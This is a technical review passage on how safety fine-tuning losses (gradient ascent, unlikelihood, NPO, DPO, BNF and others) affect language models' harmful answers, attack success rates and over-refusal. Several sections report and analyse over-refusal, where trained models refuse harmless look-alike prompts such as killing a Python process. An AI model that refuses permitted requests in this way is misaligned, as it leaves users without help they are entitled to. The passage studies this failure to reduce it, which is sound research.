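Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) used gradient ascent in an older experiment, reported in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*. Gradient ascent has no built-in limit on how far it pushes a model away from harmful responses. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 7,356 conversations in which ChatGPT responded safely to someone seeking harmful information, mixed with about 34,000 ordinary examples. For a second model, the first 200 updates also used a harmful version of each conversation, and the rest of the training used SFT alone. Based on the reported batch size, those 200 updates were about 5% of the training.

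The researchers added several safeguards to keep gradient ascent under control. In the 200 updates, the loss for each batch was, apart from division by the number of responses,

$$L = \sum_{\text{safe}} \ell \; + \sum_{\text{harmful},\ \ell > 1} \ell \; - \; 0.1 \sum_{\text{harmful},\ \ell \le 1} \ell$$

where ℓ is the SFT loss on one response. If the loss of a harmful response is at most 1, training raises it, with a weight of only 0.1. Once the loss exceeds 1, the sign changes, and training makes the harmful response *more* likely, with the same weight as a safe one.

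If ℓ is the usual average per token, a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical token probability of .37. A model that assigns harmful text probabilities this high can still write it fluently. Training also applied ordinary SFT to any harmful response that started out less likely than this, ten times as strongly as it applied gradient ascent to the others. The threshold prevented runaway training, but it may also have taught the model some harmful responses.

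The results conflict. The next table shows the number of correct choices on the 58 harmlessness questions of the HHH test, calculated from the reported scores. It also shows the average attack success rate for 200 harmful questions, each asked in three ways. GPT-4 judged whether the responses were harmful, and on a sample of 400, its labels matched those of three human experts more than 98% of the time.

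| Training | Harmlessness questions right | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | .477 |
| Ordinary conversations only | 40 | .473 |
| SFT with safe responses | 41 | .421 |
| Gradient ascent, then SFT | 47 | .492 |

After gradient ascent, the model made better choices but answered more harmful requests than it did after SFT, and slightly more than before training. When asked the 200 questions with no attempt to defeat its safeguards, it answered 10 harmfully, compared with 3 after SFT and 5 before training. It did worse than the SFT model in all three ways of asking, with about 42 more harmful answers in 600 attempts. This difference is stronger evidence than the six extra correct choices out of 58, although the 600 attempts reuse the same 200 questions.

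Bhardwaj and Poria attribute the worse result to noise from unstable training. During the 200 updates, the model lost more than 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and half a point on TruthfulQA, while training on safe responses steadily raised TruthfulQA by about two points. Performance was also very sensitive to the learning rate. With continuous gradient ascent or a larger penalty weight, the model collapsed and stopped producing text. Later SFT repaired the general damage, with final MMLU scores of 46.49 with gradient ascent and 46.69 without, but the model remained less resistant to harmful requests.

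An early test of the unlikelihood penalty also went badly, so these problems may not be specific to gradient ascent. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) fine-tuned models on human preference data, including HH-RLHF. Hired raters compared each model with one trained by the researchers' own method, which puts good and bad responses together in the training text and labels them with words such as "good" and "bad". The table shows the raters' harmlessness judgments.

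| Model | Preferred | Tied | Researchers' method preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5% | 35.9% | 49.6% |
| SFT | 18.6% | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| SFT plus unlikelihood penalty | 14.5% | 28.7% | 56.8% |

SFT reduced the deficit against the researchers' method from 35 percentage points to 25, while SFT with the penalty increased it to 42. The order was the same for helpfulness. The comparison between SFT with and without the penalty is indirect because raters never saw the two models' responses side by side. Still, the penalized model was also worse than SFT at identifying the preferred conversation in HH-RLHF, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to separate good responses from bad ones.

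Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty damages the model's ability to generate text. The data probably made this worse because, as they observe, the good and bad responses in HH-RLHF are often similar. PT-ALIGN is less prone to this problem because the responses in its pairs are very different. Tuan and Wang found that unlikelihood training on the same dataset behaved much like SFT, so the result also depends on the details of training. Liu and colleagues do not report their penalty weight, so a smaller one might have worked better.

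### Choosing an answer and writing one

Gradient ascent could improve Vicuna's choices and still make its responses more harmful because the two tests measure different things. In the HHH test, the model reads two finished answers, and the program calculates which one the model is more likely to select. This measures whether the model can recognize the better answer, not whether it would write that answer or a similar one when given only the request.

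Other tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to two supplied answers without showing them side by side. This is closer to what the loss changes, but it still ignores every other answer. Suppose a model could respond to a harmful request in the following ways, with invented probabilities before and after training with a penalty:

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The safe answer in the test | .02 | .01 |
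| The harmful answer in the test | .03 | .001 |
| Any other safe response | .45 | .389 |
| Any other harmful response | .50 | .60 |

Before training, the model gives the harmful answer in the test a higher probability than the safe one. Afterwards, the safe answer is ten times as likely as the harmful one, so the model's test result improves. But the total probability of a harmful response rises from .53 to .601, because all the probability lost by the penalized answer and the safe responses goes to other harmful responses. Likelihood displacement can cause this kind of shift, but nobody has measured whether it happened in Bhardwaj and Poria's model.

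PT-ALIGN's results show a milder disagreement between the choice test and the written responses. The models trained with KTO and SFT wrote almost equally harmless responses, with scores of 0.44 and 0.43, but the KTO model got 52 of the 58 harmlessness questions on the choice test right and the SFT model got 57.

Tests of written responses are more relevant to harmlessness because users see what the model writes. But these tests depend on a judge and can give high scores to gibberish or to a model that refuses everything. Choice tests don't require judging free text and can use carefully matched answers, so they are better for checking whether a model distinguishes good responses from similar harmful ones. Improvement on both kinds of test would be much better evidence than improvement on only one.

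### Neutral and toxic versions of the same sentence

Klein and Nabi (2024) come closer to testing near misses in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, which presents a method for reducing toxic language. They used a model without safeguards to write several neutral and several toxic paraphrases of each sentence, so the toxic examples keep much of the meaning of the neutral ones. For example, "The essay should be improved" and "The essay is total garbage" express a similar opinion, but only the second is abusive.

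Their loss does not use the unlikelihood penalty. It calculates the average perplexity of the neutral paraphrases, c, and gives each paraphrase a similarity score based on how far its own perplexity, φ, is from that average:

$$s = e^{-|\varphi - c|} \qquad L = -\log \frac{\sum_{\text{neutral}} s}{\sum_{\text{neutral}} s + \alpha \sum_{\text{toxic}} s}$$

The published score also has a factor 1/τ, which cancels out of the fraction. The weight α sets how much the toxic paraphrases count. Suppose α is 1 and two neutral paraphrases have perplexities of 8 and 10, which average 9. If a toxic paraphrase also has a perplexity of 9, the fraction is .42. If the toxic paraphrase's perplexity rises to 14, the fraction rises to .99 and the loss falls close to zero.

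Lowering the toxic perplexity to 4 would have exactly the same effect, because the formula uses only the distance from the average. The loss therefore does not require toxic text to become less likely. Unlike SFT, it also does not directly reward making neutral text more likely. In practice, training did make toxic text less likely.

Klein and Nabi tested Mistral-7B by asking it to continue toxic statements, then used a classifier to label the continuations. They also measured how similar each continuation was to the original statement. High similarity can mean that the model is repeating the statement, and very low similarity can mean that the output is meaningless.

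| Training | Toxic continuations | Similarity to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | .48 |
| Neutral paraphrases only | 65.1% | .77 |
| Toxic paraphrases only, penalized | 0% | .08 |
| Both, in the contrastive loss | 4.3% | .40 |

Training only on neutral text, the equivalent of SFT, almost doubled toxicity, and using only the penalty on toxic text made the model produce strings of single characters. Combining the two worked far better. The number of examples also mattered. With only one neutral and one toxic paraphrase per sentence, 17.2% of continuations were toxic, and this rate varied considerably between runs.

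This is the largest advantage over SFT in any of these experiments, but the baseline was unusually weak. The neutral-only model was trained on isolated sentences and their paraphrases rather than on good responses to toxic statements. Klein and Nabi attribute its higher toxicity to more copying of the input, because a copied toxic statement counts as toxic. SFT on polite replies might have done much better. DPO on the same model reduced toxicity to 7.35%, but results varied by about three points between runs, so the contrastive loss may not be better than DPO.

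The loss also made some good text less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. On a validation set of non-toxic sentences, perplexity rose from 3.03 to 3.59, or 18%. It rose more on toxic sentences, from 5.04 to 7.94, or 58%, so the model did learn to separate the two. Scores on most general benchmarks fell by about one percentage point or less, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 71% to 68%.

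## Safety training from harmful responses alone

Penalizing harmful responses can make a model harmless even if the training data contains no safe answers to harmful requests. Lu and colleagues trained models on ordinary instructions and 1,000 penalized harmful responses, and the models gave almost no harmful answers on standard tests. With only 100 harmful responses, a plain likelihood penalty barely outperformed SFT on safe answers for one model, but a penalty based on word meanings still worked well. Neither penalty prevented over-refusal, even though the researchers had added no refusals to the data.

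### Why leave out the safe answers

Safe responses are harder to get than harmful ones because they have to come from people or from a model that is already safe, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which Bianchi and colleagues used. Harmful responses can come from the model that developers want to make safe. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, and then gave it harmful requests, which it readily answered. They used OpenAI's moderation tool to select 1,000 harmful responses. Harmful responses have less of an advantage now than in 2024, because many models can write safe responses cheaply.

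The other argument is that the "good" responses in safety datasets are sometimes harmful. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, report that both responses were unsafe in 47% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, so a model trained on the preferred responses would learn from unsafe text almost half the time. The measured rate depends on the judge. An automatic classifier flagged only 8% of the preferred responses in that dataset as toxic, but 34% of those in HH-RLHF. The argument applies mainly to preference data, where a good response is only the better of two, and much less to refusals that researchers have checked by hand.

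### Penalizing likelihood or meaning

Lu and colleagues combined 20,000 Alpaca examples with up to 1,000 harmful responses. They applied the SFT loss to the Alpaca examples and tested two penalties on the harmful responses.

The simpler penalty, which they call NLCL, is −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the whole harmful response. They derived it from ORPO by setting the odds of the missing good response to one. This leaves log(1 + o_b), where o_b is the odds of the harmful response, which equals −log(1 − P). Their code probably normalizes this penalty for length, which would explain why they used weights as high as 55. In a response of 50 equally likely tokens, a normalized penalty with that weight pushes each token about as hard as a token-level penalty with a weight of 1.

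The other penalty uses the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats two probability distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. Here, the work is the amount of probability moved times the difference in meaning between the tokens, which the researchers measure by comparing the tokens' vectors. Training *increases* the distance between the model's prediction and the harmful token. In practice, Lu and colleagues maximize a simpler quantity, derived from a lower bound on the EMD:

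$$D = \Bigl\lVert e_h - \sum_w p(w)\, e_w \Bigr\rVert^2$$

where e_w is the vector of token w, scaled to length one, and h is the harmful token. The sum is the average vector of the model's prediction.

The exact distance could have been used instead of the lower bound, since it is just as easy to compute. All the probability has to move to a single token, so the exact distance is 1 − e_h · m, where m is the average vector. Expanding D gives twice the exact distance, minus one, plus the squared length of m. The last term rewards predictions that concentrate on words with similar meanings. D also cannot exceed 4, so the loss cannot decrease without limit, as it can in gradient ascent.

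Suppose the harmful word is "mix" and the model might instead write "combine" or "but". For simplicity, each word has a two-number vector: (1, 0) for "mix", (0.96, 0.28) for its near-synonym "combine", and (0, 1) for "but". The table compares a likelihood penalty on "mix", which training lowers, with D, which training raises.

| Probabilities of "mix", "combine" and "but" | Likelihood penalty | D |
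|---|---|---|
| .60, .30, .10 (before training) | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0, .90, .10 (all moved to "combine") | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0, .30, .70 (all moved to "but") | 0 | 1.12 |

The likelihood penalty is zero in the last two rows, but D is much larger when the probability moves to a word with a different meaning. At the first step, the likelihood penalty raises the score of "combine" three times as fast as that of "but", because "combine" is three times as likely. The EMD penalty raises the score of "but" almost nine times as fast as that of "combine". The EMD penalty can therefore discourage harmful answers that use similar words to the ones in the training data.

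This could be a disadvantage for near misses. Word vectors reflect usage, and opposites often appear in similar sentences. If "together" and "separately" have similar vectors, an EMD penalty on "Store bleach and ammonia together" favors almost any other ending over the safe one.

### Harmful answers with and without safe examples

The researchers tested four pretrained models on 518 prompts from four datasets, which cover areas including malicious instructions, hateful speech and controversial topics. For comparison, they also trained each model with SFT, replacing the harmful responses with safe ones. The table shows how many of the 518 answers were harmful, by the number of safety examples in training.

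| Model | Training | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | NLCL | 0 | 13 | 12 | 55 |
| | EMD | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| | SFT on safe answers | 14 | 27 | 50 | 80 |
| Llama 13B | NLCL | 2 | 2 | 1 | 74 |
| | EMD | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| | SFT on safe answers | 5 | 9 | 16 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | NLCL | 0 | 2 | 9 | 62 |
| | EMD | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| | SFT on safe answers | 1 | 1 | 15 | 78 |
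| Llama 3.1 8B | NLCL | 0 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| | EMD | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| | SFT on safe answers | 1 | 8 | 27 | 88 |

With 1,000 examples, the penalties had a clear advantage over SFT only on Llama 7B. On Mistral and Llama 3.1, SFT on safe answers left just one harmful answer. With only 100 examples, EMD left between 5 and 10 harmful answers, while SFT left between 75 and 88. NLCL's results ranged from far better than SFT on Llama 3.1 to about the same on Llama 13B.

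Most of the difference comes from I-CoNa, the hateful speech dataset, which accounts for 61 to 71 of each SFT model's harmful answers after training on 100 examples. On the other three datasets combined, the plain penalty (NLCL) did worse than SFT. Llama 7B gave 10 harmful answers after SFT, 13 after NLCL and 0 after EMD, while Llama 13B gave 14, 34 and 5.

The comparison also favors the penalties because Lu and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each model and number of examples but did not weight the safe answers in the SFT runs. For EMD on Llama 13B, the penalty weight rose from 0.70 with 1,000 examples to 7.10 with 100, so the total strength of the penalty stayed about the same. In the SFT runs, 100 safe answers made up only 0.5% of the training data. Counting each one ten times might have closed part of the gap. The moderation tool that selected the harmful training responses also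 appears to have counted the harmful answers, so the penalties may have taught the models to avoid what that tool detects.

The penalties did little damage to ordinary responses. On AlpacaEval, the EMD models scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher than models trained on the ordinary instructions alone, while the NLCL models scored about 2 points lower in three of four cases. With 805 prompts, differences this small may be due to chance. Training with KTO on the same data did not make the models comparably safe, and it lowered Llama 7B's score from 56% to 35%. However, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, KTO was applied to a pretrained model that had not been through SFT.

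### Over-refusal without refusals

Researchers often blame over-refusal on the refusals in safety data. Lu and colleagues therefore expected that training only on harmful responses might avoid it. They tested this with XSTest, which includes both harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process?" Early in training, the penalized models rarely refused harmless prompts but were not yet safe. As they became safer, they refused more harmless prompts. When the researchers plotted over-refusal against safety at different stages of training, the penalized models and the models trained with SFT on safe answers fell along the same curve.

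Lu and colleagues' result shows that over-refusal can arise without added refusals in the training data. The models had presumably seen refusals during pretraining, and when the penalty made compliance less likely, refusing was a natural alternative. Lu and colleagues also conclude that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal. That goes too far, because refusals could still cause it in SFT even if something else causes it in penalty training.

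*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a follow-up by the same lead researcher, looked for the cause by examining how training on one prompt affects the response to another. It found that training on harmful prompts strongly affects responses to harmless look-alikes, and vice versa, and that SFT hardly changes this effect. Refusals learned for one kind of prompt therefore carry over to the other. In one small model, the probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% during training.

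Xue and colleagues tested how far this carryover extends by removing the harm from harmful training prompts, then rewriting them to be less and less like the originals. A model trained with SFT on refusals and ordinary instructions refused 71% of the prompts with only the harm removed, 64% of the moderately different versions and 45% of the most different ones. Before training, it had refused fewer than 4% of each.

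Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, give a formula for the effect. For a harmless look-alike prompt, let G_r be the gradient of the SFT loss for a refusal and G_a the gradient for a helpful answer. Let G be the average gradient from the harmful training prompts. After a small training step of size η, the log of the refusal's probability divided by the helpful answer's probability changes by

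$$\eta\, G \cdot (G_r - G_a)$$

The model becomes relatively more likely to refuse the look-alike if G is more closely aligned with the gradient for refusing it than with the gradient for answering it. Chen and colleagues measured this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of it is expected, because training on harmful prompts raises the probability of the same words the model uses to refuse look-alikes. They also found that the model's representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes were distinguishable at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers.

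Their analysis covers SFT on refusals, but the formula also suggests why a penalty has the same side effect. If G_h is the gradient of the SFT loss for a harmful response, the gradient of the NLCL penalty is −cG_h, where c is a positive number. The change is then

$$\eta\, c\, G_h \cdot (G_a - G_r)$$

Penalizing a harmful response makes the model more likely to refuse a similar but harmless request if training it to write that response would have made it more likely to answer the harmless request. This is likely, because harmful and helpful answers both comply with the request and often begin the same way, for example with "Here are the steps". SFT makes refusals more likely and the penalty makes compliance less likely, but their effects on similar harmless requests are much the same.

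### Adding harmless look-alikes

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained words from the harmful ones. Mixtral, a model without safety training, wrote the answers. After this change, neither penalty made Llama 7B as safe as before. When the researchers raised the penalty weight to compensate, the model began to give non-English answers, which had not happened in the earlier experiments.

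They attribute this to training on AI-generated text. But models also wrote the Alpaca responses and the harmful responses, and training on those alone had not caused the problem. A conflict between the two parts of the loss seems a more likely cause. The SFT term raised the probability of complying with the look-alikes, while the penalty lowered it for very similar harmful prompts. A heavier penalty may then have pushed probability toward text that fit neither.

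The kind of harmless example also matters. Xue and colleagues reduced over-refusal in SFT by adding harmless prompts worded almost the same as the harmful ones. When they used looser rewrites instead, refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 21% to 55–60%, while the attack success rate fell from 8% to about 4%. Lu and colleagues matched harmless examples to harmful ones only by individual words.

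Another approach is to teach the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before it learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* does this with a contrastive loss that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt, followed by SFT on safe answers. Because the loss compares prompts, it needs no harmful responses. On one benchmark of harmless prompts, the method raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered from 59% to 85%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 93% to 91%. Adding the look-alikes to the SFT data instead left the share of harmless prompts answered at 59%. The extra stage also reduced the model's knowledge somewhat, lowering its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%.

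Chen and colleagues also separate the representations and strip the look-alikes' gradients of the directions that harmful prompts share. No published work tests either remedy with an unlikelihood penalty instead of refusals.

### Letting the model write its own alternatives

Duan and colleagues keep the human-labeled harmful responses and replace the human-preferred ones with responses that the model writes itself. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), is a form of preference optimization. For a harmful response b and K responses y_i from the model, the loss is

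$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{p_0(y_i \mid x)} \; - \; \alpha \log \frac{p(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)} \right)$$

where p₀ is the probability under the original model, α and β are settings, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's own responses become more likely relative to the harmful one. With K = 1 and α = β, it is simply DPO with a self-written response as the preferred one. The main experiments used 11 responses per prompt, so that one harmful response among them would have little influence.

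To get these responses, Duan and colleagues prompted the model with instructions to avoid dangerous, illegal or biased content, then left the instructions out during training. D2O does therefore use safe answers, although people didn't write or label them.

The next table shows results for Alpaca-7B, a model with instruction training but no safety training. The harmfulness scores come from a reward model and can be negative; lower is better. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original.

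| Training | Good responses | Harmful responses | Harmfulness | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.36 | | 38.6% |
| SFT | Human-preferred | No | −0.35 | 35.1% | 33.2% |
| SFT | Self-written | No | −1.44 | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Gradient ascent | TruthfulQA answers | Yes | 1.21 | 20.1% | 38.6% |
| DPO | Human-preferred | Yes | −1.02 | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| DPO | Self-written | Yes | −2.97 | 52.4% | 38.6% |
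| D2O | Self-written | Yes | −4.27 | 61.8% | 38.7% |

Self-written responses worked better than human-preferred ones with both SFT and DPO, which supports the complaint about noisy data. Adding harmful responses also helped. With self-written good responses, the harmfulness score (lower is better) was −1.44 for SFT, −2.97 for DPO and −4.27 for D2O. But the SFT models used a learning rate a hundred times higher than the others, and the one trained on self-written responses scored close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. SFT had probably damaged that model, so a lower learning rate might have given better results.

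The harmfulness scores may also favor D2O, because the reward model was trained on safety labels from the same dataset as the harmful responses. It matched those labels only about 70% of the time. Human ratings provide some independent support. Two raters compared responses to 200 prompts and judged D2O more harmless than both the untrained model and a DPO model trained on the full dataset of 297,000 pairs. They rated D2O about as helpful as the DPO model.

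Gradient ascent barely changed the model, probably because the penalty was too weak. Duan and colleagues describe its poor result as catastrophic unlearning, meaning that the model lost general abilities along with the harmful ones, but its MMLU score stayed the same and its helpfulness score hardly moved. The low win rate is consistent with a nearly unchanged model because ties do not count as wins. A version of D2O with a similar win rate of 22% was at least as good as the untrained model in 80% of comparisons.

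That version left out the safety instructions when the model wrote its responses, and its harmfulness score was 1.09, little better than before training. Another version dropped the self-written responses and kept only the penalty on harmful ones, in essentially the same bounded form as NPO. Its harmfulness score was −0.91, better than SFT on human-preferred responses, but its helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.49. The penalty alone reduced harmfulness more than pairing harmful responses with ones written without safety instructions, probably because many of those were harmful too.

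Better safe answers mainly improved helpfulness. In a separate experiment on Phi-3-mini, a newer and smaller model, Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own responses and used GPT-4o to check their quality. Harmfulness fell only slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

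## When the penalty breaks the model, and the losses designed to restrain it

A penalty that lowers a response's probability without limit can destroy a model's ability to write. The best-known example is in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO and compared it with a simpler baseline that raises the log-probability of the good response and lowers that of the bad one. On a summarization task, one of the baseline's summaries began with "girl" and then repeated "when" until it ended.

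### A baseline called unlikelihood

The baseline's loss is

$$L = -\log p(g \mid x) + \alpha \log p(b \mid x)$$

where g is the good response, b the bad one and α the penalty weight. The researchers first used it to make GPT-2-large write positive film reviews. The model continued the first few words of a review, and a classifier picked the more positive continuation in each pair. They tried penalty weights from 0.05 to 1 and kept the baseline in their comparison, although DPO produced more positive reviews for the same amount of change to the model. They left it out of the experiments on summarization and dialogue because its responses there were mostly meaningless, and they blamed the unconstrained lowering of probabilities.

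Rafailov and colleagues call this baseline "unlikelihood" and cite the 2019 paper, but its second term is gradient ascent on bad responses. Unlike the 2019 penalty, this term has no lower bound.

A small penalty weight delays the problem but doesn't remove it. With α = 0.05, the penalty's push on a bad token's score approaches .05 as the token's probability approaches zero. The SFT term's push on a good token with probability p is 1 − p, which shrinks as the model learns the good response. Once good tokens have probabilities above .95, the penalty pushes harder than the SFT term, and nothing in the loss limits it.

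The result is therefore strong evidence against gradient ascent, and Bhardwaj and Poria's model also collapsed when they raised the weight on gradient ascent or ran it for longer. But the result provides little evidence about the unlikelihood penalty. That penalty has also failed, for example in the *Reasons to Reject?* variant that penalized every token of bad responses and never converged. Such failures are better explained by training that rewards ordinary words in good responses and penalizes the same words in bad ones than by a penalty that grows without limit.

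### How DPO slows itself down

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, attribute the collapse to feedback. In gradient ascent, each fall in a token's probability speeds up the next, whereas SFT slows down as a token becomes more likely.

DPO adds a brake by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself. Its loss on one response pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(g \mid x)}{p_0(g \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}\right)$$

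where p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, β is a setting and σ is the logistic function. A shorter form is easier to work with. Let R be the factor by which training has changed the good response's probability, divided by the same factor for the bad one. The loss is then log(1 + R^−β), and its gradient is β times the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+R^{\beta}}$$

times the gradient of log p(b) − log p(g). Without w, this would be the baseline above with α = 1.

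Suppose the frozen copy gives the good and bad responses a probability of .02 each. The table shows the loss and the weight at several points training might reach.

| Good response | Bad response | R | Loss, β = 1 | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .02 (start) | .02 (start) | 1 | 0.69 | .50 | .50 |
| .01 | .04 | 0.25 | 1.61 | .80 | .53 |
| .04 | .002 | 20 | 0.05 | .05 | .43 |
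| .01 | .0005 | 20 | 0.05 | .05 | .43 |

In the second row, training has moved the pair the wrong way, and the weight rises. In the third, the good response is twice as likely as before and the bad one a tenth as likely, so with β = 1 training on this pair has almost stopped. The last row has the same loss and weight, although the good response has become half as likely. The DPO loss therefore cannot distinguish this drop, called likelihood displacement, from the improvement in the third row.

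The weight depends on how far the model has moved from the frozen copy, not on whether it ranks the two responses correctly. A pair starts with a weight of .50 whether the frozen copy ranks it correctly or badly wrong.

The brake is also weak when the two responses are nearly identical. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the weight drops to .05 only when R reaches about six trillion. Two entirely different responses of 100 tokens each reach this with a change of only about 15% in the probability of each token. In the bleach example, the two responses differ only in the last word, so the odds between "separately" and "together" would have to change by a factor of six trillion.

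Mao and colleagues make the same point with two arithmetic solutions that are identical except that one contains "3 + 5 = 8" and the other "3 + 5 = 7". The model gives the right digit a probability of .8 and the wrong one .05. They put the gap between the log-probabilities at 1.2, which is correct only for base-10 logarithms; in the natural logarithms that DPO uses, it is 2.8. Even so, if the frozen copy rated the two solutions equally, the weight with β = 0.1 is still .43. A larger β would reduce the weight sooner on this pair, but too early on pairs with little text in common. The same difficulty would affect safety data in which a dangerous answer differs from a safe one by a word or two.

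DPO learned something from bad responses that SFT on good ones missed. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries in about 61% of comparisons, while further SFT on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve results. On HH-RLHF, DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat the preferred responses in the dataset. But GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, so this comparison didn't directly measure harmlessness.

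### Penalties without a good response to compare

DPO needs pairs, and harmful responses often come without a matching safe one. KTO works without pairs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe its form as similar to that of their own loss, NPO, which uses only bad responses. They get NPO by removing the good response from DPO:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}$$

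Zhao and colleagues added this penalty to SFT on refusals. At first it pushes as strongly as gradient ascent, and then the push weakens.

The setting β determines how soon the push fades. With β = 0.5, the push has halved when the bad response is 9 times less likely than at the start. With β = 0.1, the response must become about 59,000 times less likely, and with β = 0.01, about 10⁴⁸ times. How fast the push fades matters more for NPO's stability than the loss's lower bound, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits for it. The loss has a lower bound at all three settings, but with β = 0.01 it behaves like gradient ascent for as long as anyone is likely to train.

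Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-class model with nearly unrelated training examples, NPO moves away from the starting model far more slowly than gradient ascent does. Gradient ascent's distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO's grows with the logarithm. A rough calculation shows why. Let d be the drop in the bad response's log-probability. If the push is constant, d after t steps of size one is t. If the push shrinks like e^−d, d is about log(1 + t). After 1,000 steps, d is 1,000 in the first case and about 6.9 in the second.

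The unlikelihood penalty slows down in the same way, because its push shrinks along with the bad token's probability. It differs from NPO mainly in how strong the push is at the start. If a bad token has a probability of .001, the unlikelihood push begins at .001, while NPO begins with nearly the full force of gradient ascent. NPO can therefore suppress responses that the unlikelihood penalty would barely affect.

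### Adding an SFT term to each kind of penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. They first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget the facts about 1, 5 or 10% of them. They counted forgetting as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never been trained on those facts.

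When gradient ascent was used to forget 1% of the authors, it did best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. Adding an SFT loss on the authors to be kept did not prevent this. Stopping early can help, but the best time to stop varied between tasks without a clear pattern. With 5 or 10% of the authors, gradient ascent never met the standard for successful forgetting, with or without the SFT loss.

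The same SFT loss improved NPO. On the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance. Raising it to 5 improved general performance further but made forgetting worse. The researchers suggest that the SFT term preserves sentence structure while NPO removes the specific facts. With the SFT term weighted at 12, NPO could forget 90% of the authors.

This supports combining SFT with a penalty that fades, and it shows that an SFT term cannot stop a penalty that doesn't fade from breaking the model. However, the SFT data here covered different questions from the penalized ones, whereas in contrastive fine-tuning it usually includes a good response to the same prompt. The definition of success also differed. After NPO with the SFT term, the model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent false statements, but developers would want a refusal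 or a safe answer to a harmful request. Models trained by SFT or DPO to say "I don't know" also gave that answer to commonsense questions, a problem closer to over-refusal.

### A brake on every token

Mao and colleagues put the brake on individual tokens. Their loss, Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF), looks like SFT with a softened target. For each token of a response, the target probability is

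$$f = \min\left(\frac{p}{p_0},\, 1\right)$$

where p is the token's current probability and p₀ its probability under the frozen copy. The rest of the target is shared among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The loss on a response of T tokens is

$$L_{\text{BNF}} = \mp\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{j} f_{t,j}\,\log p_{t,j}$$

with a minus sign for good responses and a plus sign for bad ones. Here j runs over the vocabulary, and training treats the target as fixed when it calculates gradients.

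Apart from the division by length, the push that lowers a bad token's score is

$$f - p = p\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \quad \text{when } p \le p_0$$

The push is greatest at the start and shrinks toward zero as the token's probability falls, but never reaches it. It equals the unlikelihood push, p, times a constant. The gradients for all the other tokens match as well, so once a bad token falls below its starting probability, p₀, BNF is the unlikelihood penalty with a separate weight for each token, λ = (1 − p₀)/p₀. The table compares the pushes for a token that was likely at the start and one that was not, with λ = 1 for the ordinary unlikelihood penalty.

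| Starting probability | Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | BNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | .60 | .40 | .60 | .40 |
| .60 | .06 | .94 | .06 | .04 |
| .02 | .02 | .98 | .02 | .98 |
| .02 | .002 | .998 | .002 | .098 |

BNF's penalty is initially as strong as gradient ascent, then weakens as the unlikelihood penalty does. If a good and a bad response have the same length, their BNF gradients cancel exactly on every word before the responses first differ, while the ordinary unlikelihood penalty drives those words toward a probability of 1/(1 + λ). BNF therefore looks well suited to near misses.

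When a good token falls below its starting probability, BNF's push to restore it also fades. For a token that has dropped from .60 to .06, SFT pushes up with a force of .94 and BNF with only .04. BNF may therefore do little to reverse likelihood displacement once it has begun.

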